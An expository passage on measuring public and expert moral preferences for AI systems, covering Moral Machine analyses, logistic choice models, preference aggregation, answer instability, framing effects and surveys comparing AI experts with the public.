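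Awad and colleagues also found that the differences correlate with culture and economic conditions. Respondents from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for sparing the larger group, while those from collectivistic cultures, which emphasise respect for older people, had a weaker preference for sparing the young. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, presumably because they see more rule-breaking go unpunished. Individual differences mattered less. For instance, men and women both preferred to spare women, although the preference was stronger among women. None of the six personal characteristics the researchers checked reversed any of the nine preferences.

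Users chose to take part, so none of these figures is an estimate of what a country's population thinks. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this, but point to the cultural patterns as support for the results. The more a country differs culturally from the United States, the more its users' answers differ from those of American users, with a correlation of 0.49. This is good evidence that users weren't clicking at random, but it doesn't show that they were typical of their compatriots. Young, online Japanese and Americans could differ from each other in the expected ways and still differ from older people in their own countries.

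Only 492,921 users, roughly a fifth of the total, answered the questions about themselves, so researchers know little about the rest. The number of respondents per country also ranged from 101 to 448,125. If an analyst pools the answers, the best-represented country gets more than four thousand times the weight of the least-represented one.

### From choices to weights

An AMCE describes the average effect of a feature in the cases that respondents saw. To predict a particular new case, a designer usually needs a *choice model*, which turns the features of two options into the probability that people will choose one over the other. The standard version is the logistic model:

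P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (x_a − x_b)))

x_a and x_b are the lists of features of the two options, and w is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying each difference in features by its weight and adding up the results. If the total is zero, the probability is 0.5. The higher the total, the closer the probability is to 1. AI developers use the same formula, often called the Bradley–Terry model, to learn from people's comparisons of a language model's answers.

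Suppose each extra life has a weight of 0.8 and obeying the law has a weight of 1.2. A car can spare either two jaywalkers (option a) or one pedestrian crossing legally (option b). Option a saves one more life, which adds 0.8, but the people it saves broke the law, which subtracts 1.2. The total is −0.4, so the probability that people choose to spare the jaywalkers is 1 / (1 + exp(0.4)), or about 0.40. With three jaywalkers, the total would be +0.4 and the probability about 0.60.

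The designer estimates the weights by *maximum likelihood*, which means finding the values that make the respondents' observed choices most probable. In a simple survey, the designer can do this by hand. If 69 per cent of respondents spare two people over one when everyone obeys the law, the weight of an extra life is ln(0.69/0.31), or 0.8. If 77 per cent spare one lawful pedestrian over one jaywalker, the weight of obeying the law is ln(0.77/0.23), or about 1.2. From these weights, the designer can predict how respondents would choose between two jaywalkers and one lawful pedestrian without asking them.

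The prediction could be wrong, because the formula assumes that each feature adds the same amount regardless of the others. People might care about jaywalking when one person does it but not when a whole crowd does. The designer can check by asking some respondents about the new case. If 55 per cent spare the two jaywalkers, instead of the predicted 40 per cent, the model needs an extra term for the combination of features. It may also need separate weights for the second, third and fourth extra life, since people may not value each equally. Designers can also replace the sum with if-then rules extracted from the same answers, as Awad, Anderson and colleagues propose.

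Even if the model predicts people's choices accurately, the designer must still choose a rule for acting on those predictions, and the survey data fit two different rules equally well. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.40 that a person would spare the jaywalkers. The designer could have the car always spare the lawful pedestrian, because most people would, but the car would then act against the wishes of 40 per cent of people in every such crash. Or the car could choose at random and spare the jaywalkers in 40 per cent of such crashes, which matches the survey but treats people in identical situations differently.

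### Combining people's models

A probability of 0.40 can mean that 40 per cent of people would always spare the two jaywalkers, or that everybody is torn and would spare them 40 per cent of the time. A designer who pools all the answers can't tell the difference. One solution is to estimate a separate model for each respondent and then combine the models.

Kieslich and colleagues modelled public preferences by surveying people about software that detects tax fraud. They recruited respondents from a German panel in March 2021 and analysed the answers of 1,099 people. Each person rated eight versions of the software from 1 to 7. The versions differed in which of seven principles they met: explainability, fairness, security, accountability, accuracy, privacy and machine autonomy, meaning no human supervises the system. The researchers fitted a regression to each person's eight ratings to find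 how much each principle raised or lowered them, then averaged the results across respondents.

On average, the public seemed to want a bit of everything. Accountability raised a version's rating by 0.80 points, fairness, privacy and security by 0.66 each, accuracy by 0.64, explainability by 0.57 and machine autonomy by 0.32. But few respondents resembled this average. When Kieslich and colleagues grouped people with similar weights, they found five types:

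| Group | Share of respondents | What affected their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ethically concerned | 31% | All seven principles about equally |
| Indifferent | 24% | None of the principles very much |
| Safety concerned | 15% | Privacy, security and accountability |
| Fairness concerned | 15% | Fairness, accuracy and accountability |
| Human in the loop | 14% | Strong opposition to machine autonomy |

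A developer who followed the average would remove human supervision, because autonomy has a positive average weight. The last group would object, since supervision is almost the only issue it cares about.

Individual models also need more data than most people are willing to provide. Kieslich and colleagues had to estimate eight numbers (seven weights and a baseline) from each person's eight ratings, which left no rating to test whether the model fitted that person. This matters for the ethically concerned group, whose members on average gave one version 6.34 out of 7 and every other version less than 2.3. These ratings suggest that many of them would accept only software that met every principle. The regression gives them seven similar weights, so it would predict a fairly good rating for software that met six of the seven principles, even though they might well have rejected it.

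Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) applied the idea of individual models to self-driving cars in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used answers from 1.3 million Moral Machine users and proceeded in four stages:

1. Collect each user's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Estimate a set of weights for each user, with a choice model very similar to the logistic one.
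3. Average the users' weights to get a single summary model.
4. When a new dilemma arises, use the summary to work out which option the users would elect.

The users can thus "vote" on a crash that none of them has seen, and the car doesn't have to run 1.3 million models just before impact. Noothigattu and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions about how people choose, several standard voting rules would pick the option that scores highest in the summary model.

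But averaging weights can give a different result from counting votes, because one person's lopsided weights can outweigh a majority, as the earlier example with three people showed. The logistic formula creates a related problem. Larger weights mean more predictable choices, so someone who answers consistently will get larger weights, and more influence on the average, than someone with the same priorities who answers less consistently. A designer can rescale everyone's weights to the same size, but this also removes any real differences in how strongly people feel.

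In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) raise a different objection. They consider a population with a majority and a minority, where everyone within a group has the same preferences. They prove that when the two groups disagree, averaging lets a minority of, for example, 30 per cent prevail in less than 30 per cent of cases, even if everyone answers honestly. They also prove that this shortfall grows as the groups' views move further apart.

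Suppose that 70 per cent of people care only about the number of lives saved and 30 per cent care only about how many of the people saved obeyed the law. Averaging their weights gives 0.7 for lives and 0.3 for obeying the law. When the two groups disagree, the minority prevails only if the difference in law-abiding people is more than 2.33 times the difference in lives. Each case can be drawn as an arrow, with the difference in lives on one axis and the difference in law-abiding people on the other. If all directions are equally likely, the minority wins about 26 per cent of the disputed cases. The two groups' weights, drawn in the same way, are at a right angle. If they were 150 degrees apart, and so closer to opposites, the minority's share would fall to about 13 per cent.

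People may also answer dishonestly. A majority that understands the procedure can exaggerate its preferences to pull the average towards its own view, and the minority can do the same in response. Feffer and colleagues show that the two groups don't always reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answers. When they do, the majority wins every disputed case.

This is a serious problem for anyone who defends averaging as a compromise. It is less clearly a reason to prefer ordinary voting, because a majority that votes on each crash separately would win every dispute even when everyone is honest. The objection assumes that a minority should win a share of disputes proportional to its size, which many people would accept for dividing a budget but perhaps not for deciding whom a car hits. Feffer and colleagues discuss choosing a person at random and following that person's preferences.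 A minority of 30 per cent would then win 30 per cent of the disputed cases, but a pedestrian's survival would depend on who was chosen.

### Surveys about public rules

The car surveys above all ask what a system should do, so they provide inputs for a decision rule. Researchers can also use conjoint analysis to ask people what public rules should aim for, who should write them and which systems they should ban. A dilemma survey can't measure these preferences, because someone may choose to spare the child in every crash and still want the government to forbid carmakers from considering age, perhaps because they don't trust carmakers with the power to rank people.

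*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) reports a 2019 survey about banning AI systems, which drew 932 people from opt-in online panels in Germany, the UK, India, Chile and China. Each respondent saw five pairs of "algorithms" and had to choose which one in each pair should be prohibited. The algorithms varied in seven features: the risk of unemployment for people like the respondent, the creation of new jobs, privacy, how easy the algorithm was to understand, discrimination, the field of use, and whether it made choices between people and things.

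Economic effects mattered in all five countries. Compared with no risk, a high risk of unemployment made respondents more likely to prohibit an algorithm, by 15 percentage points in Germany, 11 in the UK and Chile, and 7 in China. In India, a somewhat high risk raised the probability of a ban by 7 points. Creating new jobs reduced it by 7 to 14 points across the five countries, although the Indian result was statistically weak.

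Countries differed much more on ethical features. Collecting data without consent raised the probability of a ban by 22 points in Germany and 14 in the UK, but had no detectable effect in Chile. Discrimination raised it by 17 points in Germany and 10 in the UK, while the effects in China (4 points) and India (2 points) were too small to distinguish from chance. Ehret suggests that people in richer countries may give ethical features more weight relative to economic ones. The samples are small for such a comparison, averaging fewer than 200 people per country, and the Indian sample was mostly urban, educated men.

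Whether an algorithm made choices between people and things had no clear effect on respondents' answers. This might surprise readers who know the debate about crash dilemmas, although choosing between a person and money differs from choosing between two people. Respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, even if they would have allowed or banned both. Ehret's results therefore show which features make people see one system as worse than another, but not how many systems they want to ban.

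*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a much larger survey, on the design of regulation. It covered 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either safety or innovation, came from government or technology firms, and applied at the national or international level.

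Lundgren and Tallberg mainly report *marginal means*. The marginal mean of a feature is the average probability that respondents choose a proposal that has it:

marginal mean of safety = P(chosen, given that the proposal aims for safety)

When a feature has two alternatives, the AMCE is the difference between their marginal means. Proposals that aimed for safety won about 56 per cent of the time and proposals that aimed for innovation about 44 per cent, a difference of 12.5 points. The other two effects were much smaller. The table gives each feature's effect, in percentage points, on the probability that respondents choose a proposal. An asterisk marks effects that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

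| | Safety, not innovation | Technology firms, not government | International, not national |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | −1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | −10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | −2.9 | +2.9 |

The effect of 12.5 points isn't directly comparable with the Moral Machine's 49 points for age, because in about 43 per cent of Lundgren and Tallberg's pairs both proposals had the same aim, so safety couldn't affect the choice. Where the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about 61 per cent of the time to produce the overall result. The corresponding figure for sparing the young is about 75 per cent. That difference is still large, but much smaller than the one between the two AMCEs.

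Lundgren and Tallberg used the same kind of additive model as the one for crashes to predict support for all eight possible combinations of features. Their coefficients imply that the most popular combination, government regulation for safety at the international level, would win about 59 per cent of comparisons, and the least popular, national self-regulation by firms to promote innovation, about 41 per cent. They consider the first close to the EU's AI Act and the second close to the current American approach, and conclude that some major powers' policies do not match what citizens want.

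This conclusion goes somewhat further than the survey supports. Respondents could choose "people's safety" without learning its possible downsides, such as delayed medicines or lower wages, and every real law has some downside. The phrasing also matters, because Ehret asked which algorithm *should* be prohibited, which is closer to asking for a judgement than Lundgren and Tallberg's question about which proposal people *prefer*.

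The overall figure also depends on how the researchers combined the countries. Each country contributed about 2,000 respondents, so South Africa counts for as much as India, which has over twenty times as many people. Weighting the seven national results by population instead reduces the preference for safety from 12.5 points to about 5, because the effect was weakest in India and China. An international body that wanted to follow public opinion on AI would have to decide whether to ask what a typical country's citizens want, which suits equal weights, or what most people in these countries want, which suits population weights.

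## How far expert and public answers can be trusted

A preference model can't be more reliable than the answers that go into it, whether they come from fourteen experts or two million website visitors. A designer can check both kinds of answer by asking again later, changing details that shouldn't matter, comparing what people say with what they do, and considering who could rig the result. Researchers have checked the public's answers much more than experts' answers, so having little evidence against experts is a weak reason to trust them.

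### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers which of two patients should get the only available kidney. There were ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 such questions. The researchers repeated six pairs of patients, shuffling the layout to make them harder to recognise. In the larger of two experiments, each of these pairs appeared twice per session, and the researchers analysed the 52 people (of 82) who had answered at least 300 questions.

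When one patient had a clearly better claim, almost everyone chose that patient every time. On the three controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time on average. This is a bigger problem than it sounds, because even someone who tossed a coin on all twenty occasions would depart from their more common answer only about 41 per cent of the time. A person who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

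People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They wavered most when the weights estimated for them gave the two patients similar scores. Unfortunately, a designer learns the most from these close cases. An easy choice, such as preferring a patient with 20 years to gain over one with 5, reveals little about how many years would outweigh an extra dependant.

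Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions. Two models of the same person predicted the same choice for about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, compared with about 73 per cent for models of two different people. The real difference between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with others is probably larger than seven points. Each same-person model used a single session, while the models of different people used all their sessions, and models with less data make more errors. Even for a simulated person who followed one fixed rule perfectly, single-session models made the same prediction only 89 per cent of the time.

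An overlapping team ran a larger version of the experiment. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what they cared about. A designer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those caused by reflection, but both produce the same choices.

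For 153 participants, both the answers and the estimated weights were unusually unstable. A model trained on one of these participants' own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than a model of someone in the most consistent group, and it usually became less accurate as time passed after training.

Random inconsistency in people's answers does less harm in a large survey than in a model of one person, because the survey averages over many people. If supporters of each option are equally likely to pick the other by mistake, a 60–40 result moves towards 50–50 but doesn't reverse. Averaging doesn't help if many people change their answers in the same direction, for example because they all stop paying attention to the waiting list.

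### Order and wording

By the early 2010s, experiments had shown that irrelevant details sway ordinary people's judgments about moral cases. Some philosophers replied that these experiments don't show that trained experts are swayed too. The Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this argument the expertise defence.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order changed all three groups' judgements by similar amounts. It also changed which principles the philosophers accepted, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Depending on the order, 62 or 46 per cent of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine.

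A second experiment by the same researchers, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), gave experts a better chance. In it, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics judged versions of the trolley problem that most philosophers know well. In the usual case, somebody flips a switch to divert the trolley. In another, somebody pushes or drops a person into its path to save five. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), respondents rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when they saw that case first and 4.2 when they saw it second. The order of the cases affected philosophers no less than the other academics.

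Half the respondents had to wait 15 seconds after each case, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long to answer, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Specialising in ethics didn't help either. Among philosophy professors who specialised in it, 26 per cent rated the two cases equally when the switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42 to 52 per cent, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

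Schwitzgebel and Cushman also varied the wording of a choice between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When the options were worded in terms of lives saved, 32 per cent of philosophers and 43 per cent of the other academics chose the gamble. When equivalent options were worded in terms of deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers and 83 per cent of the other academics did.

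The respondents' answers could be rational if, as the psychologist David Mandel has suggested, people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and read the number of deaths in the same way. The certain option would then be better in the first wording than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the wording also affected experts who knew the puzzle and so would have known that the numbers were exact. They also cite Tobia and colleagues, who found that philosophers' verdicts depended on whether they imagined themselves or somebody else acting. The effect was about as large as in other people, but ran in a different direction.

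These results count against paying ethicists to label thousands of cases. They are less relevant to a body like the German commission, most of whose members weren't philosophers and which debated its rules for months. Judgments about rules may also be more stable than verdicts on cases. In the 2015 experiment, philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect was 59 per cent after one order of cases and 62 per cent after the other, so the earlier effect on principles did not reappear. However, too few philosophers answered under the original conditions for this to be conclusive.

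### Forcing people to choose

Moral Machine users had to choose which of two groups would die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that users had seemed to favour unequal treatment only because they could not choose equal treatment. They recruited samples that roughly matched the US and UK populations and kept 2,352 people after attention checks. Half had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The rest could also answer that cars should treat both equally.

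In the first group, 87.7 per cent chose to save women. In the second, 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment. Both results can be accurate, because people in the first group who thought sex should make no difference still had to choose, and even a very slight leaning was enough to decide their answer. The 87.7 per cent figure therefore shows which way people lean when they have to choose, but almost nothing about how much they care.

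In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who ran the original survey, objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's questions. Two of the answer options stated whom the car would kill, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They pointed out that the third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tested a more neutral version on 843 Americans, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Support was still 92.6 per cent for ignoring gender and 84.7 per cent for ignoring status, but 53.1 per cent now wanted cars to spare people who obey the law.

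Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that users could set after the 13 dilemmas. Each of the nine preferences had a slider, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status was the midpoint. The preferences for sparing younger people and people who cross legally remained strong. But each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on their earlier choices. People often stay close to a starting value, so the sliders probably made the survey's original results look more reliable than they were.

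The two teams' data agree more than their exchange suggests. When people can ask for equal treatment, most want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, as the German commission did. A designer who trained a car on the forced choices alone would give it biases that most respondents would reject. The teams still disagree about age. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment, but Moral Machine users kept favouring the young.

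Equal treatment can also mean different things. If the woman is in one lane and the child is in the next, a car could ignore their ages and stay in its lane, or it could choose a lane at random so that each has the same chance. Bigman and Gray mean the first, since they suggest a car can treat people equally by failing to detect their features. Their respondents never had to choose between the two.

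### One word, several meanings

Views on language models are a clearer example of people agreeing on a word but not on what it means. In the PRISM survey, 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries were asked to write two to five sentences telling an AI model how it should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was by far the most common, at 49 per cent, while most values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers.

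Some of the people who wanted truthfulness meant that the model should cite its sources, others that it should pass on expert opinion, and others that it should state unpopular views. These aims can conflict when most experts agree, because a model that defers to them will disappoint a user who thinks truthfulness means questioning them. If a developer asked these people to rate the importance of truthfulness from 1 to 7, they might all answer 7, and the developer would wrongly conclude that they wanted the same thing.

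The answers averaged only 40 words, so people probably wrote what came to mind first. Sorting the answers also took judgement. Two people who independently coded the same sample reached a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 49 per cent is therefore approximate, although the answers clearly differ in meaning.

Experts, too, can all endorse equality and mean different things by it, as utilitarians and Kantians do. But an expert committee, unlike a survey respondent, can publish a definition.

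### What people say and what they would buy

If people's answers don't predict their behaviour, they may not buy a car that follows those answers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans that compared what people approve of with what they would buy. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one.

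A third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car with a relative. They still tended to think it moral for the car to sacrifice them both to save more people. But their median rating of how likely they would be to buy such a car was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which people would like others to use the car that saves the most lives but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers. Governments often solve such problems by making everybody follow the same rule, but respondents were mostly against that here. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. If self-driving cars prevent many crashes, a law requiring them to save the most lives could lead to more deaths overall by putting people off buying them.

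All these figures come from surveys, which compare people's moral judgements with their stated intentions, not with actual car purchases. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the results reflected opinion at the start of a new debate and might not last. Simulated driving is a little closer to real behaviour. A virtual-reality experiment, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), found that people's choices at the wheel mostly fitted the aim of minimising overall harm, but the participants knew that neither they nor anyone else would die.

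People who support a rule for cars but wouldn't buy a car that follows it aren't necessarily lying or confused. Many people think they ought to give more to charity than they do, and they may be right. The gap matters because a designer has to decide whether to model people's judgements or their purchases. It is even less useful for testing experts' judgements, since a commission member's refusal to buy a car that follows a rule they support may be hypocritical without making the rule wrong.

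### Rigging the answers

People in these studies have had little reason to cheat, but that could change if cars or language models acted on the answers. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers systems that are supposed to follow society's combined values. (He is not the Baum who wrote with Steingrüber and with Slavkovik.) He defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes those values so that the outcome suits the person who took it.

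The designers of such a system have to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and Baum shows that they can use each decision to steer the result. A carmaker could survey only its own customers, who have more reason than pedestrians to protect passengers. It could leave out the option of equal treatment, which in Bigman and Gray's experiment turned an overwhelming preference for equality into an overwhelming preference for saving women. Or it could try several ways of combining the answers and keep the one that gives the result it wants.

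Other people can interfere with the system once it is running. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everybody who holds rival values, so a system built to follow the values of everyone currently alive would adopt the killer's. Voters also often misreport their preferences to get a better result, and Baum cites proofs by Gibbard and Satterthwaite that under common conditions no voting method can remove the incentive to misreport.

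Under Baum's definition, manipulation can also be good. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and most people think that is fine. So designers need a standard for telling acceptable influence from unacceptable. They can't get it by asking what society values, because that influence may already have shaped the answer. Baum concludes that they must either adopt a separate ethical standard or give up on following society's combined values.

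Baum acknowledges that very few AI systems work this way yet, and that most of those are for research. His evidence comes mainly from politics, where voter suppression, gerrymandering and disinformation are common. This evidence is a good reason to expect attempts at manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often they would succeed.

Experts are easier to manipulate than the public in one way, because there are so few of them. A company has to influence many people to shift the average of a million survey answers, but it may need to win over only two or three members of a panel of fourteen, or persuade the minister to appoint sympathetic ones. However, the panel's names and reasons are usually public, so critics can examine them, while few people outside a survey team would notice that an answer option was missing.

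### Whether real cars face these choices

Even honest, stable answers are useless if they answer the wrong question. A common objection to crash dilemmas is that they are far-fetched. In the Moral Machine, it is certain who will die on each path. A real car would have noisy sensors and uncertain predictions, so it might not be able to tell a child from a short adult, and in nearly every emergency it would simply brake.

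Savulescu and colleagues reply that self-driving cars will sometimes face situations much like a trolley problem, such as when a woman with a pushchair steps out too late for the car to stop. Bonnefon and colleagues add that with millions of cars on the road, even improbable events will happen, and that programmers need a rule for them in any case. These replies show that a car needs some rule for rare emergencies, but not that the rule deserves much attention, since a manufacturer might save far more lives by improving the brakes.

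Savulescu and colleagues have a better answer, which is that programmers also have to decide how cars spread risk among different kinds of road user in ordinary driving. As an invented example, suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the opposite lane. If the car leaves a narrow gap, 4 cyclists and 1 passenger die in every hundred million such manoeuvres. If it moves over towards the lorry, 2 cyclists and 2 passengers die. The wider gap saves two cyclists but kills one more passenger. An engineer who values a passenger's life more than two cyclists' lives would keep the narrow gap, and one who values all lives equally would move over. Whatever gap the engineer chooses implies a relative weight for passengers' and cyclists' lives, even if nobody writes it down.

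Cars sometimes have to trade one person's safety against another's, so the objection fails if it denies this. But it is still a reason not to use the Moral Machine's numbers to set the gap. People who would spare a pedestrian from certain death may feel differently about a tiny risk spread over everyone who cycles. Bonnefon and colleagues say that their scenarios left out uncertainty. They ask, for example, whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcyclist because its passenger is more likely to survive the crash than the rider. A designer who wants to weight such risks would do better to ask people about them directly.

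Age and gender received the most publicity, but they are the features least relevant to ordinary driving rules. A rule for overtaking a cyclist, for example, doesn't need to include the cyclist's age. The balance between passengers and other road users matters much more in this kind of decision, and it comes up on almost every journey.

### What a better survey can repair

Many of these faults have practical remedies. Researchers can add an option for equal treatment and test several wordings of it. They can ask about risks instead of deaths that are certain, and follow up a word like "truthfulness" with cases where its meanings conflict. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session may be enough if the answers are obvious or if 80 to 90 per cent stability is acceptable. For decisions as serious as who gets a kidney, they want researchers to repeat the questions. Keswani and colleagues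 would also ask people for their reasons, to help distinguish a change of mind from a lapse of attention.

Repeating questions takes time. Researchers can try to save some of it through active learning, which means choosing each new question based on a person's earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that its success depends on the designer's assumptions about people's preferences and about how much their answers vary. A program that looks for the most informative question will tend to pick close cases, which are also the cases where people contradict themselves.

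Designers can use some of the same remedies with experts. They can show each panel member a case in both wordings, point out any contradiction, and ask the member to resolve it and explain how. This is easier with fourteen people than with a million. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest that telling experts to think of other wordings won't be enough.

Researchers can only partly correct for wording effects. They can show each wording to half the respondents, so that neither dominates. For the disaster question put to philosophers, this would give about 56 per cent in favour of the gamble. If two-thirds of them had seen the wording about deaths, the figure would have been 63 per cent. Neither figure can be taken as the philosophers' real view, because each depends on the mix of wordings the researchers chose.

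A person's sincere answers can also conflict. Someone may think that cars should sacrifice their passengers and still refuse to buy one that does, or may choose one patient on Monday and, after thinking it over, the other on Friday. More survey data would describe these conflicts more precisely, but a designer would still have to judge which answers to follow.

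## Where expert and public models disagree

Expert and public models differ most clearly over age. The German commission's rule 9 forbids cars to distinguish people by age, but Moral Machine users spared the young about 75 per cent of the time when they had to choose between young and old people. A car that ignored age would match a randomly chosen user's choice in only about half of such cases.

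The survey and the rules conflict on only some points. The table lists the nine preferences, from strongest to weakest, beside the commission's position on each.

| Preference of Moral Machine users | The commission's position |
|---|---|
| Humans over animals | Agrees (rule 7) |
| More lives over fewer | Leaves it open |
| Young over old | Forbids it |
| Law-abiding people over jaywalkers | Unclear whether this is a personal feature |
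| High social status over low | Forbids it, though status is not among its listed examples |
| Healthy weight over overweight | Forbids it |
| Women over men | Forbids it |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Partly agrees, since people who create a risk may not sacrifice those who don't |
| Staying on course over swerving | Has no rule |

Awad and colleagues point out that the public would strongly support programming cars to save the greater number of lives, even though no regulation requires it. A manufacturer that did this would be using public opinion to fill a gap the experts had left, without overruling them. But a commentator in *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, the Science Media Center's collection of expert reactions to the Moral Machine, thought German legislators had less freedom than this implies, because they would have to apply the constitutional court's reasoning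 about hijacked aircraft to traffic dilemmas too, even though ethicists dispute it.

The conflicts over sex, weight and social status are probably much smaller than they look, given Bigman and Gray's evidence on equal treatment, but the conflict over age is harder to dismiss.

Awad and colleagues conclude that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will "inevitably" face a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children in a dilemma. The need for an explanation seems clear, but the backlash is a prediction, since the survey did not test how people would react to a real crash. A backlash would also require the public to learn that the car could have hit someone older instead. Opposition would probably vary by country. The preference for sparing the young is much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one, so a Japanese version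 of rule 9 might face less resistance than a French one.

### AI researchers and the public

Other researchers have compared experts with the public more directly, by asking both groups the same questions. Their experts, however, are people who work on AI. In 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. It counted as experts people living in the United States whose work relates to AI and who had been authors or presenters at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, reported these results:

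| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
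| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI well | 62% | 53% |

The experts are much more optimistic overall, but they worry about inaccurate information and bias as much as the public does. Both groups worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much.

These figures are two years old. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Public opinion had therefore barely changed since 2024, but the survey had no expert sample, so it doesn't show whether the gap has changed. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index compares the two groups, but *When experts and the public see AI differently*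 (Rossi, 2026) notes that it uses Pew's 2024 data. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* notes that the same data are behind the Index's most striking comparison, in which 73 per cent of experts but only 23 per cent of the public expect AI to be good for jobs.

A German team examined how the two groups form their overall views. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do, such as creating many jobs or coming to see humans as a threat. The journal *AI & Society* published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. Each respondent rated 15 scenarios, chosen at random, for how likely they were within ten years, how risky for the respondent personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers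 analysed the answers of 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average ratings were:

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +13 | +25 |
| Personal risk | +35 | +19 |
| Usefulness | −5 | +15 |
| Overall value | −20 | −4 |

Even the experts' overall verdict was slightly negative. The two groups also largely agreed on which scenarios were more likely, with a correlation of 0.73. The public gave higher odds than the experts to AI destroying humanity, escaping human control or making people lonely. The experts gave higher odds to AI improving health, but also to AI favouring certain groups of people.

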